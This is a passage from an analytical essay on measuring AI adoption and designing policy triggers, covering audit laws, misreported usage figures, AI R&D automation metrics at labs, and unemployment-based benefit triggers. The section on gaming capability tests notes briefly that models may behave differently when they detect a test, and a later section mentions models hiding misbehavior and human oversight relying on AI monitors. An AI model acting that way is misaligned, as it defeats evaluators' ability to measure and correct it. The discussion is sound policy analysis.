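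Using published audits to measure adoption would imply that about 5 percent of employers used hiring algorithms, which is very unlikely given how common surveys suggest they are. Missing audits also do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same program and only one would be covered, depending on how each described its hiring process. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named after.

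Employers also have a financial reason to avoid an audit. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation reaches $547,500 in a year, but a published audit that shows bias could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it picks 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all of the published audits reported one above it. Employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply.

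The city did little to correct this at first. State auditors found at least 17 problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right agency. The agency has since become more aggressive, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That may lead more employers to disclose that they use AI, and a rise in filings would then reflect better enforcement rather than more use of AI.

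### Who gains from a high or low figure

The same organization can have reasons to report both more and less AI use, depending on who is asking.

| Who reports | Reasons to report more | Reasons to report less |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Attract investors and customers | Avoid duties for large services |
| Employer | Look efficient, or qualify for an AI grant | Avoid audits, layoff disclosures or payments to workers |
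| Employee | Meet a manager's target | Seem harder to replace |
| Laid-off worker | Qualify for help with AI-related job loss | None, in most cases |

Reported figures fall when reporting AI use brings new duties and rise when it brings new benefits, even if actual use stays the same. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program that began in 1962, provided training and extended unemployment insurance to workers who lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring. Dunn, writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, proposes a similar program for AI, in which workers could qualify automatically when they receive a layoff notice. If the notice had to name AI as the cause for workers to qualify, workers and unions would want employers to name it. New York's layoff notice has a box for this, which no employer has ticked. Many employers might agree to name AI if it led to benefits, since the government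 would be paying and the layoffs would look less harsh.

If a program helps only people who lose their jobs because of AI, a jump in layoffs attributed to AI after it begins would be weak evidence that AI had become more harmful. It would be safer to help everyone who loses a job while a national indicator is above its threshold. Nobody would then need to prove what caused a particular layoff, though the program would cost more.

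An indicator's past figures are a poor guide to how well it will work once a law depends on it. Most companies that publish AI usage data today have no legal duties that depend on the figures. If a legislature created such duties, a threshold based on the old data could be wrong from the day the law took effect.

### Checking the figures

Auditing billing records would catch a provider that invented usage or left out paying customers, but not most of what happened at Meta and Amazon, where the models did process the tokens. To find waste, somebody has to ask what people used the tokens for. Shopify, which had one of the first token leaderboards, has its head of engineering check in with the biggest spenders. It also renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and now cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly spikes until they confirm it was intentional. A regulator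 could similarly examine a random sample of customers whose use had grown unusually fast.

Regulators can also compare the figures that a company produces for different purposes. A provider wants to show investors a high user count and regulators a low one. If the law required the same definition in both reports, the provider could not reduce its legal duties by reporting fewer users without also disappointing investors. This would not work for a private company that makes no public disclosures to investors, or for a service whose investors care only about revenue.

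Figures from anonymous government surveys are probably the hardest to manipulate. About 20,000 businesses answer each round of the Census Bureau's survey, so it would typically take about 200 false answers to move the national adoption rate by one percentage point. No business gains or loses anything directly from its own answer. A trade association could still urge its members to answer a certain way, particularly if a high rate would trigger a tax on AI.

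Congress is also considering mandatory reporting. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills on AI and jobs introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, several of which aim to improve the data. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require businesses and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, and would make the combined results public. House members introduced their own version in June 2026. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and New York's experience suggests that employers will rarely disclose voluntarily that AI played a part.

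Congress would get better data by asking employers about staffing and software purchases instead of the causes of layoffs. An employer can dispute whether AI caused a layoff, but it is harder to dispute how many claims clerks it employed in January and June, or when it bought software to process claims. Statisticians could then compare companies that bought the software with similar ones that did not, as the researchers in Denmark did with chatbots. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would collect some of this information every year. The bill applies to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Employers would also report how often they use AI and which positions they leave unfilled, according to a description of the proposal in National Law Review. In late August, supporters were still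 asking the governor to sign the bill (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

Outsiders can sometimes measure AI use without asking anyone. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) ran 3,068 public documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost none of the text from 2021, before ChatGPT. By early 2026 it flagged an average of 7 percent of the text in the Chinese documents and 5 percent in the American ones. The highest rate, 13 percent, was at the Chinese agency that writes many of the country's rules for generative AI.

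Detecting AI-written text is useful where official records have gaps. US agencies must publish lists of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. However, Atkinson and O'Bryan's results are still too uncertain to use as a trigger. The plausible range for the Chinese average is 2 to 12 percent, and only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing. Pangram also helped to fund the study. If a rule depended on the results, agencies could paraphrase AI-written text until the detector missed it. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using the method to decide where to look more closely.

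### Gaming capability tests

Capability tests have similar problems. According to Lichtenberg, researchers at Amazon found that server settings, such as a program's time limit, can change an AI agent's benchmark score by 5 to 10 percentage points with no change to the model. A developer can therefore choose settings that raise the score for publicity or lower it to stay below a capability threshold. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem with no close parallel in counting users.

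An outside laboratory with access to a model can repeat a test under its own settings, but nobody can repeat last month's AI use. A regulator that doubts a user count therefore has to rely on whatever records the company kept. However, a developer can influence its own model's test scores much more easily than it can influence a national adoption rate, which depends on the answers of thousands of businesses. User counts for a single service have both weaknesses, because one company controls the figure and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

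## AI use inside AI companies

AI developers' reports on how they use their own models share both of these weaknesses, but they could be more useful than other adoption data. A developer can use a model to help build its successor before anyone outside the company has tested the model, so this is the only setting where adoption data might reveal a danger before public capability tests do.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. This automation ranges from a model suggesting hypotheses at a researcher's request to teams of agents choosing the experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Taken far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor.

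### Faster progress and less understanding

Automated research could bring dangerous abilities sooner. It could also speed up work on defenses, but Chan and colleagues worry that safety research is harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehavior. Governments would not speed up to match. If a legislature takes two years to respond to a new ability and AI progress is twice as fast as before, the law will pass after what used to be four years of progress.

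The people in charge may also understand less of what their company is building. Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore." It also cites a randomized experiment in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, though this result may not apply to experienced researchers.

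Automation could narrow the gap too. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which few human employees would accept. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass the 50 or so with the highest priority to people. People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so most of this oversight also depends on AI.

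### Why benchmarks can miss it

Most benchmarks for AI research test software engineering on tasks with clear goals, but real research also involves deciding what to work on and noticing when a result is misleading. Benchmarks also saturate. By August, saturation had made Anthropic less confident in rating the risk from automated research as low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

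Public benchmark results also leave out unreleased models, which matter most here. Including their results makes it hard to believe that progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue this from Anthropic's released models alone.

Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics are lagging indicators. But a metric that lags behind automation can still register it before harm occurs, because a company takes time to turn faster research into a more dangerous model.

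### Where researchers' time goes

One proposal is to install software that records how much of the day researchers spend on tasks such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. A steady shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent on review would show how much oversight people do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has a section on researchers' time, so at least one company thinks this is measurable.

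However, more hours of review don't necessarily mean better oversight. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If they also spent twice as long on review, each line of code would get a quarter of the review time it used to. The software would also miss ideas that people have away from their desks, and a change in the company's priorities could shift how everyone spends their hours without any new automation. Employees may also reasonably object to being watched.

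### AI's part in big decisions

Chan and colleagues also propose that companies fill in a short survey whenever they make a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model. Companies would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight people exercised over the AI.

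This is probably the best of the proposed measures for detecting a loss of human control, because it covers the few decisions that matter most. It is also the easiest to distort, because people may not want to admit that they accepted a model's advice on a billion-dollar decision, and "largely unchanged" is a matter of opinion.

Token counts are a poor measure of AI's role in high-level decisions. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text the company's agents write. This is only mildly reassuring, because a recommendation to start a training run can fit in one paragraph, while the code for the run may take thousands of pages.

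### Computing power and the capital share

As researchers delegate more work to AI agents, a company should use more of its computing power to run agents internally. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this with the computing power that serves customers, to separate automation from the company's general growth. But this ratio can fall even when researchers delegate more, if customers' use grows faster. For example, if internal use doubles from 10 units to 20 while a price cut triples customers' use from 40 to 120, internal use falls from a quarter of customers' use to a sixth.

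The capital share is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. It should rise as machines replace labor, and companies can calculate it from their existing accounts. But training runs easily swamp the signal:

| | Staff | Computing for research | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 80% |
| Agents replace a tenth of staff costs | $0.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 82% |
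| Bigger training runs, no new automation | $1.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 89% |

In this invented example, the change that a regulator cares about moves the figure by 2 points, while the irrelevant change moves it by 9. Counting only the computing power that runs internal agents would fix most of this problem. If that computing power cost $200 million at the start and $300 million after agents replaced some of the staff, its share of spending on staff and agents would rise from 17 to 25 percent, and larger training runs would not affect it.

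### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's two reports give the most complete public figures on delegation. The October figures below come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents complete unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents complete unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
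| Median AI use per researcher per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent workdays per researcher workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The success rates are the most informative of these, but OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. This could have a large effect on the success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but 25 percent of complex coding for inference, the software that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks rose from 20 to 40 percent of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 47 percent with no improvement in the agents.

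The other two rows measure activity. Agent workdays are running time divided by eight hours, and as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, they include agents that other agents launch. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to the total. Median spending quadrupled in about two months while average running time less than doubled, so part of the rise in spending may come from more expensive models. List prices also overstate what the work costs OpenAI. Like any token count, this one would give people a reason to inflate it if a manager or regulator attached a reward to it.

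OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent of headcount, though the question was hypothetical. The evaluation organization METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

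### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks in each category, and separate copies of Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale. The index weights each task by the human time it takes.

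In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator on at least 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Adoption on this measure is far faster than anything in the public surveys. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the logistic slope from 1 to 26 percent in half a year is

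$$b = \frac{\ln(26/74) - \ln(1/99)}{0.5} \approx 7.1$$

per year, compared with 0.4 for generative AI among American adults. At that slope Claude would have led half of the work by October. A straight line through the same two points gives February 2027. Two readings can't settle which is closer, but either date would leave a legislature almost no time to act on the August figure.

Output figures are easier to find and harder to use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, which leaves the measure little room to rise. Nor does eight times as much code mean eight times as much research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analyzed this gap. In a simple version of the problem, if coding takes a fraction $f$ of the work and becomes $g$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

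$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/g}$$

With $f$ at one half and $g$ at 8, research is only 1.8 times as fast. In this model, engineers would also produce less than eight times as much code, so some of Anthropic's extra code is probably experiments and tools that nobody would have bothered to write before.

### Whether research has sped up

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for around 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

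This supports the view that internal adoption matters, but it is weaker support for the view that adoption gives early warning. METR compares the recent pace with the period up to October 2025, and Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research four months later. A trigger based on the share of work that Claude leads would not have fired as the acceleration began. However, METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, and the broader share, which includes collaboration, may have risen earlier.

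### No value that leads to a limit

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed values of these metrics that would trigger limits. Neither company appears to have done so since, though OpenAI's November report added measurements. Anthropic's safety policy does include a threshold for a doubled pace of progress, which the company decided in November it had met, but that threshold applies to the result of automation. No given share of AI-led work or of computing power obliges Anthropic to do anything.

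The dispute over the pace threshold also shows how long people can disagree when the evidence is private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

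Choosing a threshold for one of the metrics would be harder still. Anthropic has estimated that staff productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold, about ten times the uplift it observed, to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup of labor would be enough. A tenfold threshold would be far too cautious if Anthropic is right and far too late if Redwood is.

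Equal steps in automation don't carry equal risk either. If AI did a fraction $f$ of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. That maximum is 1.35 at 26 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 20 at 95 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the possible speed, though it would look like a small change on a chart. A shortage of computing power could keep the real speedup well below these figures. Bodkin and colleagues cite researchers who are skeptical of red lines partly for this kind of reason. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk.

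Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of gate, in which an independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This tests understanding directly and avoids guessing what percentage is dangerous. But the audits don't address speed, and a team could understand every change it makes while still advancing too fast for anyone else to prepare.

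A limit on AI development has to cover the activity that creates the danger, whatever triggers it. On August 7, OpenAI required work on its Astra model to move to more secure research environments. In the following week, the processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. This implies that the total fell by only around 2 percent. The restriction was therefore adequate if the danger came from Astra, but did very little if it came from the overall pace of research.

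### Reporting in confidence

Companies have reason to keep some of these figures private. How a company divides its computing power reveals its resources and how productively it uses them, and in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing how much they use for training. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, including computing power, the capital share and AI's part in major decisions, possibly with only industry totals made public.

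Industry-wide averages would make poor triggers because they can hide a large change at one company. If four companies each delegate 30 percent of their research to AI and one of them jumps to 90 percent, the average rises only to 45 percent. The government would need each company's figure, even if it published only the average.

METR's work offers a partial model for confidential review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk from agents inside the companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, METR did not have to leave out anything important to its conclusions. But METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.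 Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached its published conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

Keeping a company's figures secret is easier to accept if the body that sees them can also act on them. METR has no authority over Anthropic, which decided what METR could publish. An agency with a legal right to the records could keep the figures private and announce only whether a company had crossed a threshold. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor its metrics, which would help an agency that lacks the staff to monitor them itself. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

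Confidentiality doesn't stop companies from gaming the measure, and may make gaming easier because fewer people can spot an odd number. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might understate automation if they fear government intervention. The top level of Anthropic's scale, for example, requires that no person be involved, so a company could keep every task below that level simply by having an employee click "approve". An agency would do better to rely on internal computing use and treat the companies' ratings as supporting evidence. Computing use is harder to relabel, although checking it requires the company's own logs.

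## Designing an automatic trigger for economic policy

Anthropic has not set a threshold on its internal automation metrics at which it would have to slow down, but it has proposed thresholds for the government. Its June 2026 economic policy framework groups possible responses into three tiers by the US unemployment rate.

Headline unemployment of about 5 percent looks normal, but workers may be losing the value of their skills faster than they can adapt. At that level, Anthropic recommends measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who had to take a worse job, and investment accounts that would eventually give every working-age adult a share in AI's gains. At about 10 percent, the government would extend unemployment benefits and regulate how fast firms displace workers. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, the country would need new taxes and new ways to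 share income. Anthropic lists candidates, including a levy on tokens, but doesn't yet endorse any.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, which summarizes a paper from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds," but it gives no values for the thresholds. The company describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The values may come from a commission of two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute. The commission will match observable signs of disruption to policy responses, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

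Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. It would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers," according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labor force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, retraining and public oversight of AI. Funding would come partly from a tax on tokens and partly from government rights to buy shares in AI companies, which would pay off only if the companies did extremely well.

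Members of Congress have also chosen unemployment as a trigger. In February, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would set off "an automatic, whole of government response" if the unemployment rate stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. Grant programs and regulators would then have to prioritize employment. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August, would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs in areas such as child care and housing.

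### Why they watch outcomes

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labor market. An adoption rate shares only one of these advantages, regular measurement. It is also hard to justify paying benefits on the basis of how many firms use AI when so little evidence shows that adoption predicts job losses.

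A program that sent help wherever ChatGPT usage was highest would have missed some of the people who were losing work. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) finds in OpenAI's data that people use ChatGPT about three times as much for the work of occupations at high risk of automation as for the work of occupations under less immediate pressure. Yet *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (OpenAI, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more since early 2024 in some less exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk.

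AI companies also benefit from triggers that don't affect their customers until unemployment rises. But this can't fully explain the choice of outcomes as triggers, because Bores, who is proud of having passed an AI safety law over the industry's objections, chose them too.

Both companies still want better adoption data. Anthropic asks for surveys of AI use, its intensity, and worker productivity at different levels of adoption. It also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and flag early signals that should trigger a response. OpenAI says labor statistics often move too slowly and recommends combining them with measures of AI capability and actual adoption. Neither company says what a government should do when adoption reaches a particular level.

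### How long outcome triggers take

The US already has an automatic outcome trigger in Extended Benefits, a program created in 1970. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. If a state's unemployment rate exceeds certain thresholds, people can claim benefits for another 13 or 20 weeks.

The program rarely takes effect because the thresholds are strict and states can opt out of the easier ones. In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note that national unemployment didn't pass 6.5 percent, one of the program's thresholds, until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession.

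The economist Claudia Sahm proposed watching the change in unemployment instead of its level. Under the Sahm rule, a recession has probably begun if

$$\bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \dots, \bar{u}_{t-12}) \geq 0.5$$

where $\bar{u}_t$ is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would use a similar national trigger for extended benefits.

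The table compares four rules in an invented case where unemployment is steady at 4 percent, then rises by 0.2 percentage points a month from January. We assume a labor force of 170 million and interpret Schatz's rule as referring to quarterly averages.

| Rule | Condition met | Figures published | Additional people unemployed when met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | April | Early May | 1.4 million |
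| Above 5.5% for two quarters | December | Early January | 4.1 million |
| Above 6.5% | January, year 2 | Early February, year 2 | 4.4 million |
| 10% | June, year 3 | Early July, year 3 | 10.2 million |

None of these rules gives warning to the people who lose their jobs first. Even with the Sahm rule, the fastest of them, a retraining program that takes ten months to set up would not open until the following March, when another 3.7 million people would be out of work.

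The Sahm rule can also miss a slow rise in unemployment, which matters for AI. If unemployment rises by a steady 0.4 percentage points a year, the three-month average is never more than 0.4 points above its low of the previous 12 months, so the rule never takes effect. After five years, 3.4 million more people would be unemployed. A trigger for AI therefore needs a threshold for the level of unemployment as well as for the change.

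Bores's indicators could detect harm that the unemployment rate doesn't show, since people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed but do lower the participation rate. Participation also falls when the population ages, so the rule should cover only people of prime working age. The wage trigger needs a list of "affected sectors," which adoption data would help compile. Having three alternative triggers increases the risk of a false alarm. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 27 percent ($1 - 0.9^3$).

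### Early triggers and healthier labor markets

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested how well faster triggers would have worked. They simulated the employment histories of people in every state, then applied 18 versions of an automatic rule to 2001 through 2015, a period with two recessions. Some versions used a Sahm trigger, and others used only the level of unemployment.

National unemployment figures worked better as triggers than state ones. After a national Sahm trigger took effect, the state's unemployment rate rose by at least another percentage point within six months in about half the cases, and it did not fall in any of them. State triggers often took effect just before unemployment leveled off or declined, partly because the first estimates of state unemployment are noisy and later revised. AI adoption rates for single states or occupations would probably cause the same problem,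 because they come from small samples.

But with a Sahm trigger, every version paid extended benefits in a healthier labor market, on average, than it did without one. The trigger can take effect when unemployment is very low and has only begun to rise, so some of the money goes to people who have a fairly good chance of finding work.

This result is weaker evidence against early triggers than it seems. Unemployment is usually lowest at the start of a recession, so a test that rewards paying benefits when unemployment is high will almost always favor waiting. The test doesn't count the value of helping someone whose benefits run out just as employers stop hiring. Still, a program that paid benefits because of AI adoption could spend most of its money before unemployment had risen at all, so an adoption trigger is much easier to defend if it starts only preparation.

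### When an alarm justifies acting

How strong a warning has to be depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that serious job losses are coming, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting when they aren't, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the net loss from failing to act when they are. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and waiting has one of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so a government should act when

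$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause serious job losses in the next two years. An adoption alarm goes off in 80 percent of cases where the losses follow and in 20 percent of cases where they don't. Out of 100 such cases, 10 would bring job losses, and the alarm would go off in 8 of them. It would also go off in 18 of the other 90. The probability of job losses after an alarm is therefore

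$$\frac{8}{8 + 18} \approx 31\%.$$

Without an alarm it is 2 in 74, or about 3 percent. The costs below are invented too.

| Action | Cost if unnecessary | Net loss if missing when needed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the computers that pay benefits | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Prepare a retraining program | $200 million | $1 billion | 17% |
| Run the program nationwide | $30 billion | $20 billion | 60% |

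The alarm affects only the retraining preparations. Running the retraining program nationwide needs much stronger evidence. Repairing the states' benefit computers is worthwhile even if the alarm never goes off. Anthropic points out that many states' benefit systems were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. It makes a similar argument for its investment accounts, which have to start before disruption is visible because the money needs time to grow.

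The 20 percent false alarm rate is the least reliable number in this example. AI adoption has risen almost continuously, so it may cross any given threshold whether or not job losses follow. If the alarm goes off in half of the cases without job losses, the probability of job losses after an alarm is only 15 percent, and preparing the retraining program is no longer quite worth it. If the alarm goes off in 80 percent of cases whether or not job losses follow, it provides no information about them.

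An indicator that better distinguishes harmful from harmless adoption would help. The ADP study's results suggest tracking how much of the work in exposed occupations is handed over to AI.

### A two-stage trigger

A two-stage trigger would use adoption to start preparations and outcomes to release money. In the earlier example, a program that takes ten months to set up could open as soon as the Sahm rule took effect in May, provided that the adoption alarm had gone off by the previous July. The alarm would only have to come early enough for the preparations to be finished and late enough that they weren't out of date, so it wouldn't have to predict when unemployment would rise.

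The government could also require both stages to trigger before it takes a given action. Suppose an outcome indicator detects 80 percent of serious AI job losses and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of other cases. An alarm from this indicator alone raises the probability of such losses from 10 to 64 percent. If the adoption alarm has also gone off and the two make independent errors, the probability is 88 percent. But requiring both alarms would detect only 64 percent of serious losses ($0.8 \times 0.8$), so the government would fail to act in more than a third of the cases where people needed help.

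Income support should therefore depend on outcomes alone. Many false alarms would be ordinary recessions, when people need benefits anyway. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* goes further and opposes any program designed specifically for AI, because nobody yet knows which workers AI will displace. A decade ago, many people might have approved special subsidies for radiologists, who are now in greater demand than ever. The article recommends improving unemployment insurance for everyone instead. This reasoning is persuasive for benefits, but people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and young people looking for their first jobs seem to be the most affected so far.

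The cause of a rise in unemployment matters more for taxes on AI and limits on its use. Under Casar's bill, companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their AI revenue and certain related transactions, whichever is more, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. These rates would rise if the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 percent. A banking crisis that pushed unemployment above that level would therefore raise the tax on AI even if AI had displaced nobody.

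Casar defends the design in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, arguing that the tax base "would grow as unemployment grows" because companies would be using more AI. That holds only if AI is causing the unemployment. The revenue may also be small compared with the problem. If taxed AI sales were $200 billion a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each, while a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment puts about 1.7 million people out of work. The tax could also discourage useful adoption. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, who expect a tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope" and would rather reform how capital is taxed in general.

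Small errors in the unemployment figure have only small effects under Casar's sliding rate. This is a clear advantage over a single threshold, where an error of 0.1 percentage points can determine whether a whole program starts.

A reasonable design would combine these elements as follows.

| Action | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Write eligibility rules, line up training providers, survey exposed occupations | AI adoption weighted by employment, averaged over six survey rounds | A fixed date, such as two years later, unless renewed |
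| Longer benefits and wage insurance | The Sahm rule or a high level of unemployment | A sustained fall in unemployment |
| Higher AI taxes or limits on displacement | High adoption and high unemployment, followed by a vote | A scheduled vote |

Limits on how fast firms replace workers fit this scheme worst, because they do most of their good before people lose their jobs, while benefits can still help afterward. In the example above, Anthropic's 10 percent tier would begin when another 10 million people were already unemployed. An earlier limit would protect more of them but could also reduce growth substantially for no reason. The best compromise is probably to draft the limits during the preparation stage and let the legislature decide when to use them.

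### Ending the program

A trigger also needs a rule for stopping. Adoption is a bad basis for one because it will probably never fall back below its threshold, so the preparations in the table end on a fixed date. Fixed dates suit benefits less well. In early 2021, for example, special pandemic benefits were due to expire on March 14 regardless of the job market. Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic 'triggers'* recommended "off-triggers" instead, which would continue the payments until the job market had recovered enough.

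The threshold for ending a program should be lower than the threshold for starting it. If benefits start above 6.5 percent and stop below it, a rate that moves between 6.4 and 6.6 percent could switch them on and off every month. The rule could instead require three months below 6 percent before benefits stop.

Lawmakers must also decide what happens to people who are receiving benefits when the program ends. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues describe someone who is six weeks into a 26-week extension when unemployment drops below the threshold. Under a "hard landing", this person immediately loses the remaining 20 weeks. Under a "soft landing", they keep some or all of them.

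If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, unemployment might never fall far enough to end the program. Anthropic distinguishes this from a temporary shock and expects to phase out some of its earlier measures in that case, because they would strengthen a link between work and income that the country might need to loosen. It also suggests that as benefits continue for years, payments should gradually move toward the same amount for everyone, regardless of past earnings. Unemployment figures can't show whether a change is permanent, so the law could require a review after, say, two years of continuous benefits to keep a temporary program from becoming permanent by default.

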